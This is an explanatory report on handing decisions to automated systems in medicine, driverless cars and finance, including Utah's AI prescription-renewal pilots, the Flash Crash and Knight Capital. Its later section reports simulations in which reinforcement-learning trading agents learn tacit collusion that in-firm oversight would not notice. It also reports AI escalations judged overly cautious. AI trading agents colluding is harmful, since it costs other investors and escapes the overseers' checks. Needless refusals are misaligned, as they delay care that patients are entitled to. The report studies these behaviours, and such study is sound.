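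The hospital then retrains the model on its records. In these, 15 of 100 patients with certain warning signs deteriorated, so the new model estimates the risk at 15%. If the hospital sends alerts only when the estimated risk is above 20%, similar patients no longer trigger one. Doctors treat fewer of them, and 30 of the next 100 deteriorate. If the hospital retrains the model again on only the latest records, its estimate returns to 30% and the alerts resume.

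The result depends on how often doctors act on the alerts. If they treat a share *a* of the flagged patients, chosen without regard to risk, the recorded risk is:

$$r = 0.30 - 0.15a$$

When doctors treat half of these patients, the recorded risk is 22.5%, which is above the 20% threshold, so the alerts continue. The recorded risk falls below the threshold once doctors treat more than two-thirds of them. So the more consistently doctors act on a good model's alerts, the more the retrained model underestimates the risk.

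People who monitor a model can make the same mistake even if it is never retrained. The original model predicted 30 cases and the hospital saw 15, so someone comparing the numbers might conclude that the model predicts too many cases and switch it off.

The hospital could lower its threshold to 10% so that the retrained model flags these patients again. But the model would then also flag patients whose risk without treatment really is between 10% and 20%, so the hospital would get more false alarms instead of missing patients.

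One model can also distort the data used to train another. If a kidney-injury alert gets patients treated early, fewer of them die, and a death-prediction model trained on their records will underestimate how dangerous kidney injury is without the alert.

Hospitals can reduce the problem by recording which alerts led to treatment and training the next model to estimate the risk without treatment. That requires records of comparable patients whom doctors didn't treat. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, the new records contain no such patients. Withholding alerts at random would provide some, but would be hard to defend when treatment halves the risk. Records from before the model was installed help until drift makes them outdated.

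In fraud detection, the feedback can instead confirm a model's mistakes. When a bank refuses a genuine payment, it may never discover its mistake. If its staff count refused payments as fraud when they retrain the model, the model learns to refuse more payments like them. A fairly cheap fix is to let through a small random share of the payments the model would refuse and see which are fraudulent. The bank loses some money to extra fraud but gets more accurate labels for retraining.

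### How common is unsupervised self-change?

Systems that go on changing themselves after deployment appear to be rare in all three sectors, though the evidence is much better for medicine. In December 2024 the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the US market were locked. The FDA is willing to consider plans with automatic updates and suggests that makers set boundaries on them, but few devices have a plan of any kind. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". These sources cover regulated devices, and a hospital's own scheduling or risk software might be updated with less scrutiny.

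Driverless cars generally get new software through company releases and don't change their own driving models on the road. Fraud detection is the most likely exception, because fraudsters change tactics quickly and vendors sell models that adjust as investigators close cases. There seems to be no public count of how many banks use these models. They mostly learn from the investigators' verdicts, which are human labels, so an adaptive model isn't necessarily unsupervised in the technical sense.

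Looking only at parameters misses some changes, however. Even when its model is locked, a language-model product can behave differently because somebody has edited its instructions, given it new documents to search or loosened its safety filters.

### What happens to the old evidence

Frequent software releases can leave too little time to show that any one version is safe, even when people approve every release. Suppose a driverless fleet covers 2 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version then drives 12 million miles. If a version has no fatal crash, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of miles) gives 95% confidence only that its fatal crash rate is below one per 4 million miles. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles. To show that a version is at least that safe, the fleet would need to drive 240 million miles without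 a fatal crash. That would take 120 weeks, or twenty release cycles.

Companies deal with this by pooling results from different versions, as Waymo does in its published crash figures. Pooling is reasonable if each version is about as good as the last or better. But a release that improves driving overall can handle one rare situation worse, such as a stopped school bus, and years of good results from older versions are little evidence of how the new one will handle it.

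Participants in the MHRA workshop worried that minor updates could together change a product's risks. If each update is allowed to lower sensitivity by 2 percentage points from the *previous* version, a model that starts at 90% can fall to 80% after five updates without failing a test. The FDA's alarm example avoids this by comparing every new version with the original device. Fibresolve's overall targets also came from the original, but for subgroups of patients, its makers compared results with those of the previous version. If they did that at every update, accuracy for one group could slowly decline while the overall figure still met its target.

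## How much medical decision-making is being handed over?

Fibresolve gives its result to a doctor, who makes the diagnosis. Most AI devices the FDA has authorised work this way, but some newer systems take over part of a decision, and a few can make the whole decision.

### One radiologist instead of two

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether software could select the scans that need two readers. In 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk scans the software also marked suspicious spots.

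An important test of screening is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a woman's clear scan and her next scheduled one. In January 2026, Jessie Gommers, Kristina Lång and colleagues published the trial's final results, with two years of follow-up, in *The Lancet*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
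| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. But the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, and the results rule out a larger one.

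This is strong evidence that fewer human readings need not make care worse. But at least one radiologist read every scan, so it doesn't support removing radiologists altogether. Some of the 76 extra cancers might never have made the women ill, and the trial covered only one country and one software product. It also didn't measure whether radiologists who use the software get worse at reading scans without it, as a Polish study of colonoscopy suggests can happen to doctors.

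### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to do this check in ordinary clinics. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes. Without a specialist reading the photographs first, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

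Before the FDA's decision, Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, and colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of an expert reading centre. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. In a clinic with 1,000 diabetic patients, 100 of whom have the disease, it would find about 87 cases and miss about 13. It would also refer about 84 patients without the disease, but a specialist would soon correct those errors. The missed cases are the greater concern, because nobody is due to check those patients' eyes for a year.

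Without an AI exam, people with diabetes often get no eye check at all. In a 2024 trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues with 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI exam during a clinic visit completed it. Only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way had an exam within six months.

This is more autonomy than most medical AI has, and the software has been on the market since 2018. But its task is narrow, and it can't treat patients. Its makers tested it against a reliable reference standard before it went on sale, and the company accepts malpractice liability for its results.

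### Utah's prescription renewals

Renewing a prescription is a treatment decision, and Utah is testing whether AI can make it alone. On 6 January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, calling it the first state-approved program in the US to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

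The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The office can arrange a company's temporary exemption from state rules if the agency that enforces them agrees.

Doctronic's system may renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers, are excluded, and Doctronic left out injectable drugs.

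A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photo with the records of Surescripts, a network that shows what pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then answers questions about why they take the drug, whether it works, and any side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software can approve the renewal.

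The system must pass the case to a doctor if the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may be having a complication. Complex cases and cases outside the guidelines also go to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one.

The agreement reduces the doctors' part in three phases:

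- In phase one, for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, for the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly, and doctors review every decision afterwards.
- In phase three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. They also analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

If the system processed 1,000 renewals in a month during phase three, doctors would check 50 to 100 of them. In phase two, doctors still review every case, but a patient may already have taken the wrong pill by the time a doctor disagrees.

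The office has since made it harder to leave phase one. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, so prescriptions for common drugs don't count toward autonomy for rare ones. The office must also approve any move out of phase one. It has removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

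Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name in all three phases. In phase three, that doctor may know nothing about the patient, so the name isn't evidence that a doctor made the decision. The state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, although patients can still sue.

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. By mid-2026, the best-known AI prescriber had therefore not renewed any prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The agreement ran until October 2026 unless the office extended it.

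### What 91% agreement means

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and either the first or a second doctor found renewal appropriate in 97%.

Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals and send 280 cases to a doctor. The first reviewer would accept about 655 of the 720 and want more information, such as a lab result, about the other 65. A second doctor would find about 43 of those 65 acceptable, leaving around 22 renewals that neither doctor would approve from the information the AI had gathered.

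The 97% figure is biased upward because the second review covered only the renewals that the first doctor had questioned, so it could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first doctor accepted.

Doctors don't always agree with one another, so 100% agreement with the AI isn't a realistic target. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and described the risks in the disputed cases as generally mild.

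Agreement shows that the AI mostly reaches the decision a doctor would reach with the same information, but not whether that information was good enough. Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes and doesn't know that their kidneys are failing. Neither the AI nor the reviewer has a recent blood test, so both approve the renewal, and the state's data record an agreement.

The office itself described this gap in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A pharmacy record may not reveal a new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug, all of which may appear in a patient's full health record. The office also concedes that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

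The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and automation bias may have made them more likely to agree with the AI. The sample was also small. Serious harm from a renewal is probably rare, and even if 250 renewals caused none, the true rate could still be about one in 80. A better test would compare rates of hospital visits and drug complications between the AI's patients and similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

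The AI's escalations also need checking. Doctors agreed with 69% of them and considered the other 31% overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. In the example of 1,000 requests, that might spare about 87 patients an unnecessary wait, but a looser system could also approve some of the 193 or so requests that were rightly escalated. State officials seem aware of this risk, writing in a data sheet quoted in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* that they "aren't rushing" to reduce the caution.

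### The medical board asks for a suspension

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that renewals are not routine paperwork, because a doctor who renews a prescription may need to adjust the dose, or may notice a side effect or find that the drug no longer works. Without this check, they said, a patient could spend years on a poor treatment.

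The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This was a good reason not to stop phase one, but a weaker answer to the board's main concern, because phase one is meant to decide whether doctors can stop approving every renewal.

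In a letter of 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe and effective. The college argued that agreement rates alone can't establish this, and wanted evaluators to look for missed problems, medication errors and unequal effects on underserved patients.

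Some earlier criticisms have led to changes. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a March opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, which objected that there were no plans for independent evaluation and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The state has since started an outside evaluation. Its May memorandum also proposed deleting a clause under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and lifting a damages cap that could be as low as $200. The opinion piece also pointed out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up and that an easy renewal removes the reason to come, a problem that is harder to fix by contract.

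The case for the pilot is that many people can't easily see a doctor. Doctronic wrote in its proposal that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Nationally, Medical Economics (2026) reports a projected shortage of up to 86,000 doctors by 2036. A patient who runs out of blood pressure pills while waiting for an appointment is also at risk.

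Existing prescription renewals are less careful than the board's letter implies. According to the memorandum, covering doctors work through queues of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. If the AI asks about side effects and a busy clinic doesn't, the AI could be safer.

No one knows how much good it would do. Supporters cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals would do little for the many patients who forget their pills, can't afford them or don't want them. About three months after launch, the office wrote in a status report on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

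The office considered requiring access to each patient's full health record, or a video visit if there was none. It instead recommended requiring Doctronic to suggest one of these, while letting the patient decline both. One reason it gave was that the drug list already left out the drugs for which records matter most. Yet in the same memorandum, the office asked for current lab results before the system renews certain blood thinners, and for a blood test soon after the first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone. Those requests are sensible, but they weaken the argument for making records optional.

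### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has approved other pilots without waiting for Doctronic's to finish. In one, Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, but not for benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must stop and call a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy.

Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its system can issue a first prescription. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults with acne send photographs of their face and answer questions, and the software chooses from treatments that people approved in advance. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin. The pilot excludes pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

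| | Doctor reviews before dispatch | Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Doctor reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctronic** | First 250 patients in the original agreement | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| **Legion** | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Random sample each month |
| **Nolla** | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly sample |

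According to the state's own description, oversight of Nolla's pilot loosens over time. Two doctors must approve each early prescription, but this is followed by weekly reviews and then monthly samples of at least 10%.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published pass marks for Legion that help in judging Doctronic's results. Doctronic's agreement lists how often it matches doctors as a benchmark but gives no figure. If the state counted matches the same way for both companies, neither 91% nor 97% would be enough for Legion to leave its first phase.

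In October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the three newest pilots could all eventually run without human review. These are Nolla's pilot, August AI's prescription renewals and Expect Fitness's exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. State officials have also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that they hope to add new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, in low-risk cases.

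The range of tasks is growing faster than the evidence from the first pilot. The state can still reverse the expansion by ending an agreement at any time, and a severe adverse event in Nolla's pilot would return every case to a doctor's review. Acne cream is also a cautious place to start, because a wrong choice will more often irritate a patient's skin than put them in hospital.

### The FDA's two questions

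A state can excuse a company only from state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The agency sets out its broader thinking in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the August 2026 discussion paper that also raised the problem of suppliers' updates. The paper sorts each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Innolitics describes the scale of independence as running from information that doesn't point to any action to information that directs an action, then supervised action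 and finally fully autonomous action. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example of the low end and prescribing medication as an example of the high end.

On this scale, Doctronic's software would probably count as supervised in phase one and autonomous in phase three, even if its code stayed the same. The possible harm would depend on the drug. Mistakenly renewing an allergy spray is a nuisance, but mistakenly renewing a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. A single risk rating for the whole product would hide that difference, so rating each function separately makes sense. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also suggests that software for patients may need tighter controls than software for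 doctors, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer.

The FDA's paper contains 26 questions, and comments are due by 19 October 2026. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't address whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses.

Law firms that advise device makers highlight different parts of the paper. Covington (2026) stresses that risk generally rises as software becomes more directive or autonomous. Crowell & Moring points to a possible concession to makers. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. With a system that prescribes, some errors would then be discovered only after patients had taken the drug.

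The FDA is already trying a version of that exchange in a pilot called TEMPO, which it announced in December 2025. Makers of digital health devices for certain chronic conditions can ask the agency not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale. In return, they collect data on patient outcomes and report it to the FDA. The devices must be for use in a payment model run by Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled Americans, that rewards better health results. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas.

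TEMPO isn't specifically about autonomous AI, and a device in it may only advise a doctor. But like Utah's pilots, it lets companies gather much of the evidence after patients have started using the product. Such evidence can easily make a device look more effective than it is. People often join a blood pressure program just after an unusually high reading, and their next reading would probably be lower even without treatment. To find out whether the device helped, the FDA would need results from similar patients who didn't use it.

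## How much control do banks and markets hand over?

Banks and trading firms stopped approving many decisions individually long before Utah considered letting its doctors do the same. Orders and payments were already numbers on a computer, which made them easy to automate, and acting faster made money. Suppose news makes a $10 share worth $10.05. The first firm to buy at the old price gains 5 cents a share, and the second finds the offer gone. If an employee needs three seconds to approve the purchase, the firm will nearly always be second. During its 2012 accident, the broker Knight Capital made about 1,500 trades a second. At three seconds per approval, checking every trade would have required about 4,500 people working continuously.

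### Trades, card payments, loans and shopping

In trading, people choose a strategy and set limits, and software decides the timing and size of each order. Fraud filters must also decide quickly, but a customer who is wrongly refused can usually fix the problem with a phone call.

Loans are different, since a bank could easily spend a day on each mortgage application. It automates these decisions mainly to save money. A wrong refusal can stop a family from buying a house, and the bank rarely discovers the mistake because it never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons, which at least gives them something to dispute.

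The newest systems are AI agents that buy or trade for a customer. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that these agents have so far mostly recommended purchases while people made the payments, but that companies are working to automate the payments too. A customer might then approve "groceries, up to £80 a week" once and never see the individual payments. Breeden said the biggest issues for regulators include how customers give consent and who pays for an agent's mistakes.

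### How many firms let AI act alone?

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that 86% of firms use AI, up from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% two years before that.

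Far fewer firms let AI act freely. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a Financial Times report on the new survey. It says that 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still bar AI from deciding trades by itself. The survey relied on self-reporting, and only about 100 firms completed it, so 2% is roughly two firms.

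The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2%, but this was the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The survey found some automated decision-making in 55% of uses. One use could be a filter that refuses thousands of cards a day and another a tool that drafts emails, so neither survey gives the share of decisions that software makes alone. Both surveys also cover only AI, so they leave out trading programs that follow fixed rules, which have sent a large part of the orders on stock exchanges for years.

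*An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey, reports that over half of financial firms were trying out AI agents and about 21% had gone beyond a pilot.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered so quickly that most people had no time to react. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) produced the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the report's summary, which starts with an investment firm that wanted protection against falling prices. The firm set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that track the S&P 500 share index.

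According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next.

- At 2:32 pm the program started selling. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first.
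- Between 2:41 and 2:44 these firms were selling too, and the E-Mini's price fell by about 3%.
- From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. The report called this a "hot potato" effect, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
- At 2:45:28 the exchange's own software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

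The hot-potato trading raised the volume, so the rule made the program sell faster just as real buyers were disappearing.

A separate crisis in individual shares lasted until about 3 pm. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. With so many buyers absent, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, which CNNMoney (2010) equated to a brief loss of $1 trillion in market value, and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

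The seller's orders were less than 9% of the volume while the program ran, so other firms' reactions were an important part of the crash. But the seller could have kept more control. For an earlier sale, it had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took over five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

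### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Two years later, an installation mistake nearly destroyed Knight Capital. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight's program for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges still contained old code, called Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had traded all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted those shares to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

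In late July 2012, a technician copied new software onto seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. No second person checked the installation, and Knight didn't require anyone to.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server repeatedly sent orders for shares that customers had already received, because it received no signal to stop.

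Senior staff noticed the unwanted shares piling up when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. While the program kept trading, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers that worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight took 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, and the SEC later fined it $12 million.

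Knight had humans on the loop, but their monitoring software didn't show the limits they were meant to enforce, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also gave staff no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

The programs in the Flash Crash and Knight's accident followed fixed rules that people had written and did not learn, so neither case shows whether machine learning is dangerous. They do show that a simple program can do enormous damage before people understand what it is doing, and that their first attempt to fix it can make things worse.

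### Limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

If people are too slow to stop a program, other software has to do it. A US rule from November 2010 requires brokers to have automatic checks that block an order from reaching the market if it would exceed a preset financial limit or looks like a mistake. Brokers must also review these checks regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

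The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or nearly $150 million a minute. If they grew steadily, an automatic firm-wide limit of $50 million would have stopped the trading after about 20 seconds.

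A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. It can't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned some unwanted shares. Since 2018, the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to have one and to test their algorithms before using them. Testing might not have saved Knight, because the new software worked on the seven servers that had it. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident.

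A circuit breaker pauses all trading in a share or a whole market. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for any share that moved 10% within five minutes, as *flash crash report* (2010) describes. Regulators later replaced this rule with moving price bands. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 also stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020.

The market-wide pause in the E-Mini gave buyers time to return. But when individual firms paused their own share trading, each pause removed a possible buyer while sellers could carry on. A kill switch can therefore protect the firm that uses it while making a crash worse for everyone else.

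### Programs that learn not to compete

These controls react to a surge of orders or a steep fall in price. A learning program could harm other investors without causing either. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated trading programs that used reinforcement learning to maximize profit. No one told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earn more than they would by competing.

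Suppose two traders know that a $10 share is really worth $13, and each share they buy raises its price by 1 cent. If both buy 100, the price rises to $12 and each trader makes $100. If both buy 75, the price rises to $11.50 and each makes $112.50. But if one buys 100 and the other 75, the first makes $125 and the second $93.75. Each is therefore tempted to buy 100, even though both make more when they both buy 75 than when they both buy 100.

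The simulations usually had two such programs. In each round, both learned the true value of a new asset and chose one of 15 order sizes. Other simulated traders bought and sold at random, some investors reacted only to the price, and a market maker set the price according to the total orders. A program could see the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. It kept an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each order size x in each situation s, and updated it after every round:

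$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,x)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,x)+\alpha\left[\pi+\rho\max_{x'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',x')\right]$$

Here π is the profit the program just made, and s′ is the next situation. The programs gave each new result a weight of α = 0.01 and multiplied estimated future profit by ρ = 0.95. They often placed random orders at first, then increasingly chose the order with the highest estimate.

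Dou and colleagues found two ways the programs came to hold back. One arose when there was little random trading and many investors reacted only to the price. The previous price then showed whether somebody had bought too much. If somebody had, both programs traded aggressively for a while, which cut their profits. Otherwise they stayed cautious. The researchers call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

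They call the other route "artificial stupidity". It appeared when there was a lot of random trading or few of those price-sensitive investors. Suppose a large order is really worth 100 and a small one 95. A few unlucky losses lower the program's estimate for the large order to 90, so it switches to small orders and rarely tries the large one again. If luck had raised the estimate to 110 instead, the program would have kept placing large orders and the estimate would have drifted back to 100, so only the mistake that favours caution lasts. When both programs make that mistake, both earn more.

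The researchers measured the result with this score:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{actual profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{cartel profit}-\text{competitive profit}}$$

A score of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the programs earn as much as a perfect cartel would. In the $13 example, traders who each bought 90 shares would make $108 and score 8 ÷ 12.5 = 0.64. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each setting. The average score was between 0 and 1 at every level of random trading they tried, and highest when there was very little or a lot of it. More programs in the market reduced collusion by either route. Wherever the programs colluded, prices were further from the assets' true value, so other investors traded at worse prices.

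In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found something similar with programs that set prices for simulated shops. The programs learned to charge more than competitors normally would and to punish price cuts. Dou and colleagues added the random trading of a financial market, which introduced the second route.

### Would it happen in a real market?

The simulated programs had far more practice than a real market could give them. Each simulation ran until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds in a row, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round a second during US trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take more than 8,000. The programs also knew each asset's exact value, and the market's basic conditions never changed.

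Firms can shorten the wait by training programs in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But a firm that does this alone isn't training against its rivals' actual programs, and programs trained separately may not learn the same behaviour. The simulations therefore show that learned collusion is possible, but they aren't evidence that it is already happening on stock exchanges.

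Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because collusion involves a secret agreement and these programs had none. The objection is fair, but other investors would lose just as much money. The missing agreement also creates a legal problem, since competition authorities look for communication or shared intent and would find neither.

Human oversight inside each firm wouldn't help much either. Staff who examined their own program would see it trading cautiously and making steady profits, which is what they wanted. Somebody would have to compare trading across firms to notice that the cautious programs were all profiting at other investors' expense.

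### When similar programs sell together

Programs that are sensible individually can also cause trouble by all reacting in the same way, which is called herding. Suppose ten funds each plan to sell $100 million of shares in a falling market. If their models react at different points, other investors have time to buy between the sales. If all ten use similar models and data, $1 billion of shares may reach the market at once, and the further fall in prices may make other models sell too. Herding also happens among people and among programs that follow fixed rules. In the crash of October 1987, many funds had programs that sold more as prices fell.

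AI could make herding worse if many firms use the same models. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports how often firms already buy AI from outside suppliers. AI could also make herding rarer if different systems trade on different things. The Bank of England is running simulations to find out which features of agents cause herding. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes Breeden's reply to members of parliament who had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened.

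### What regulators think of AI agents

The Bank has become more worried during 2026. In March, its Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on agents in payments and markets, and warned that risks could rise rapidly (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In a speech in June, Breeden said that expecting a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and suggested considering market-wide kill switches for faulty AI models. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a possible change of policy, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

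In November, Bank of England committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Two weeks later, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually or in groups. It also judged that the UK financial system had been resilient so far. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee's concerns cover payments and investment services as well as trading.

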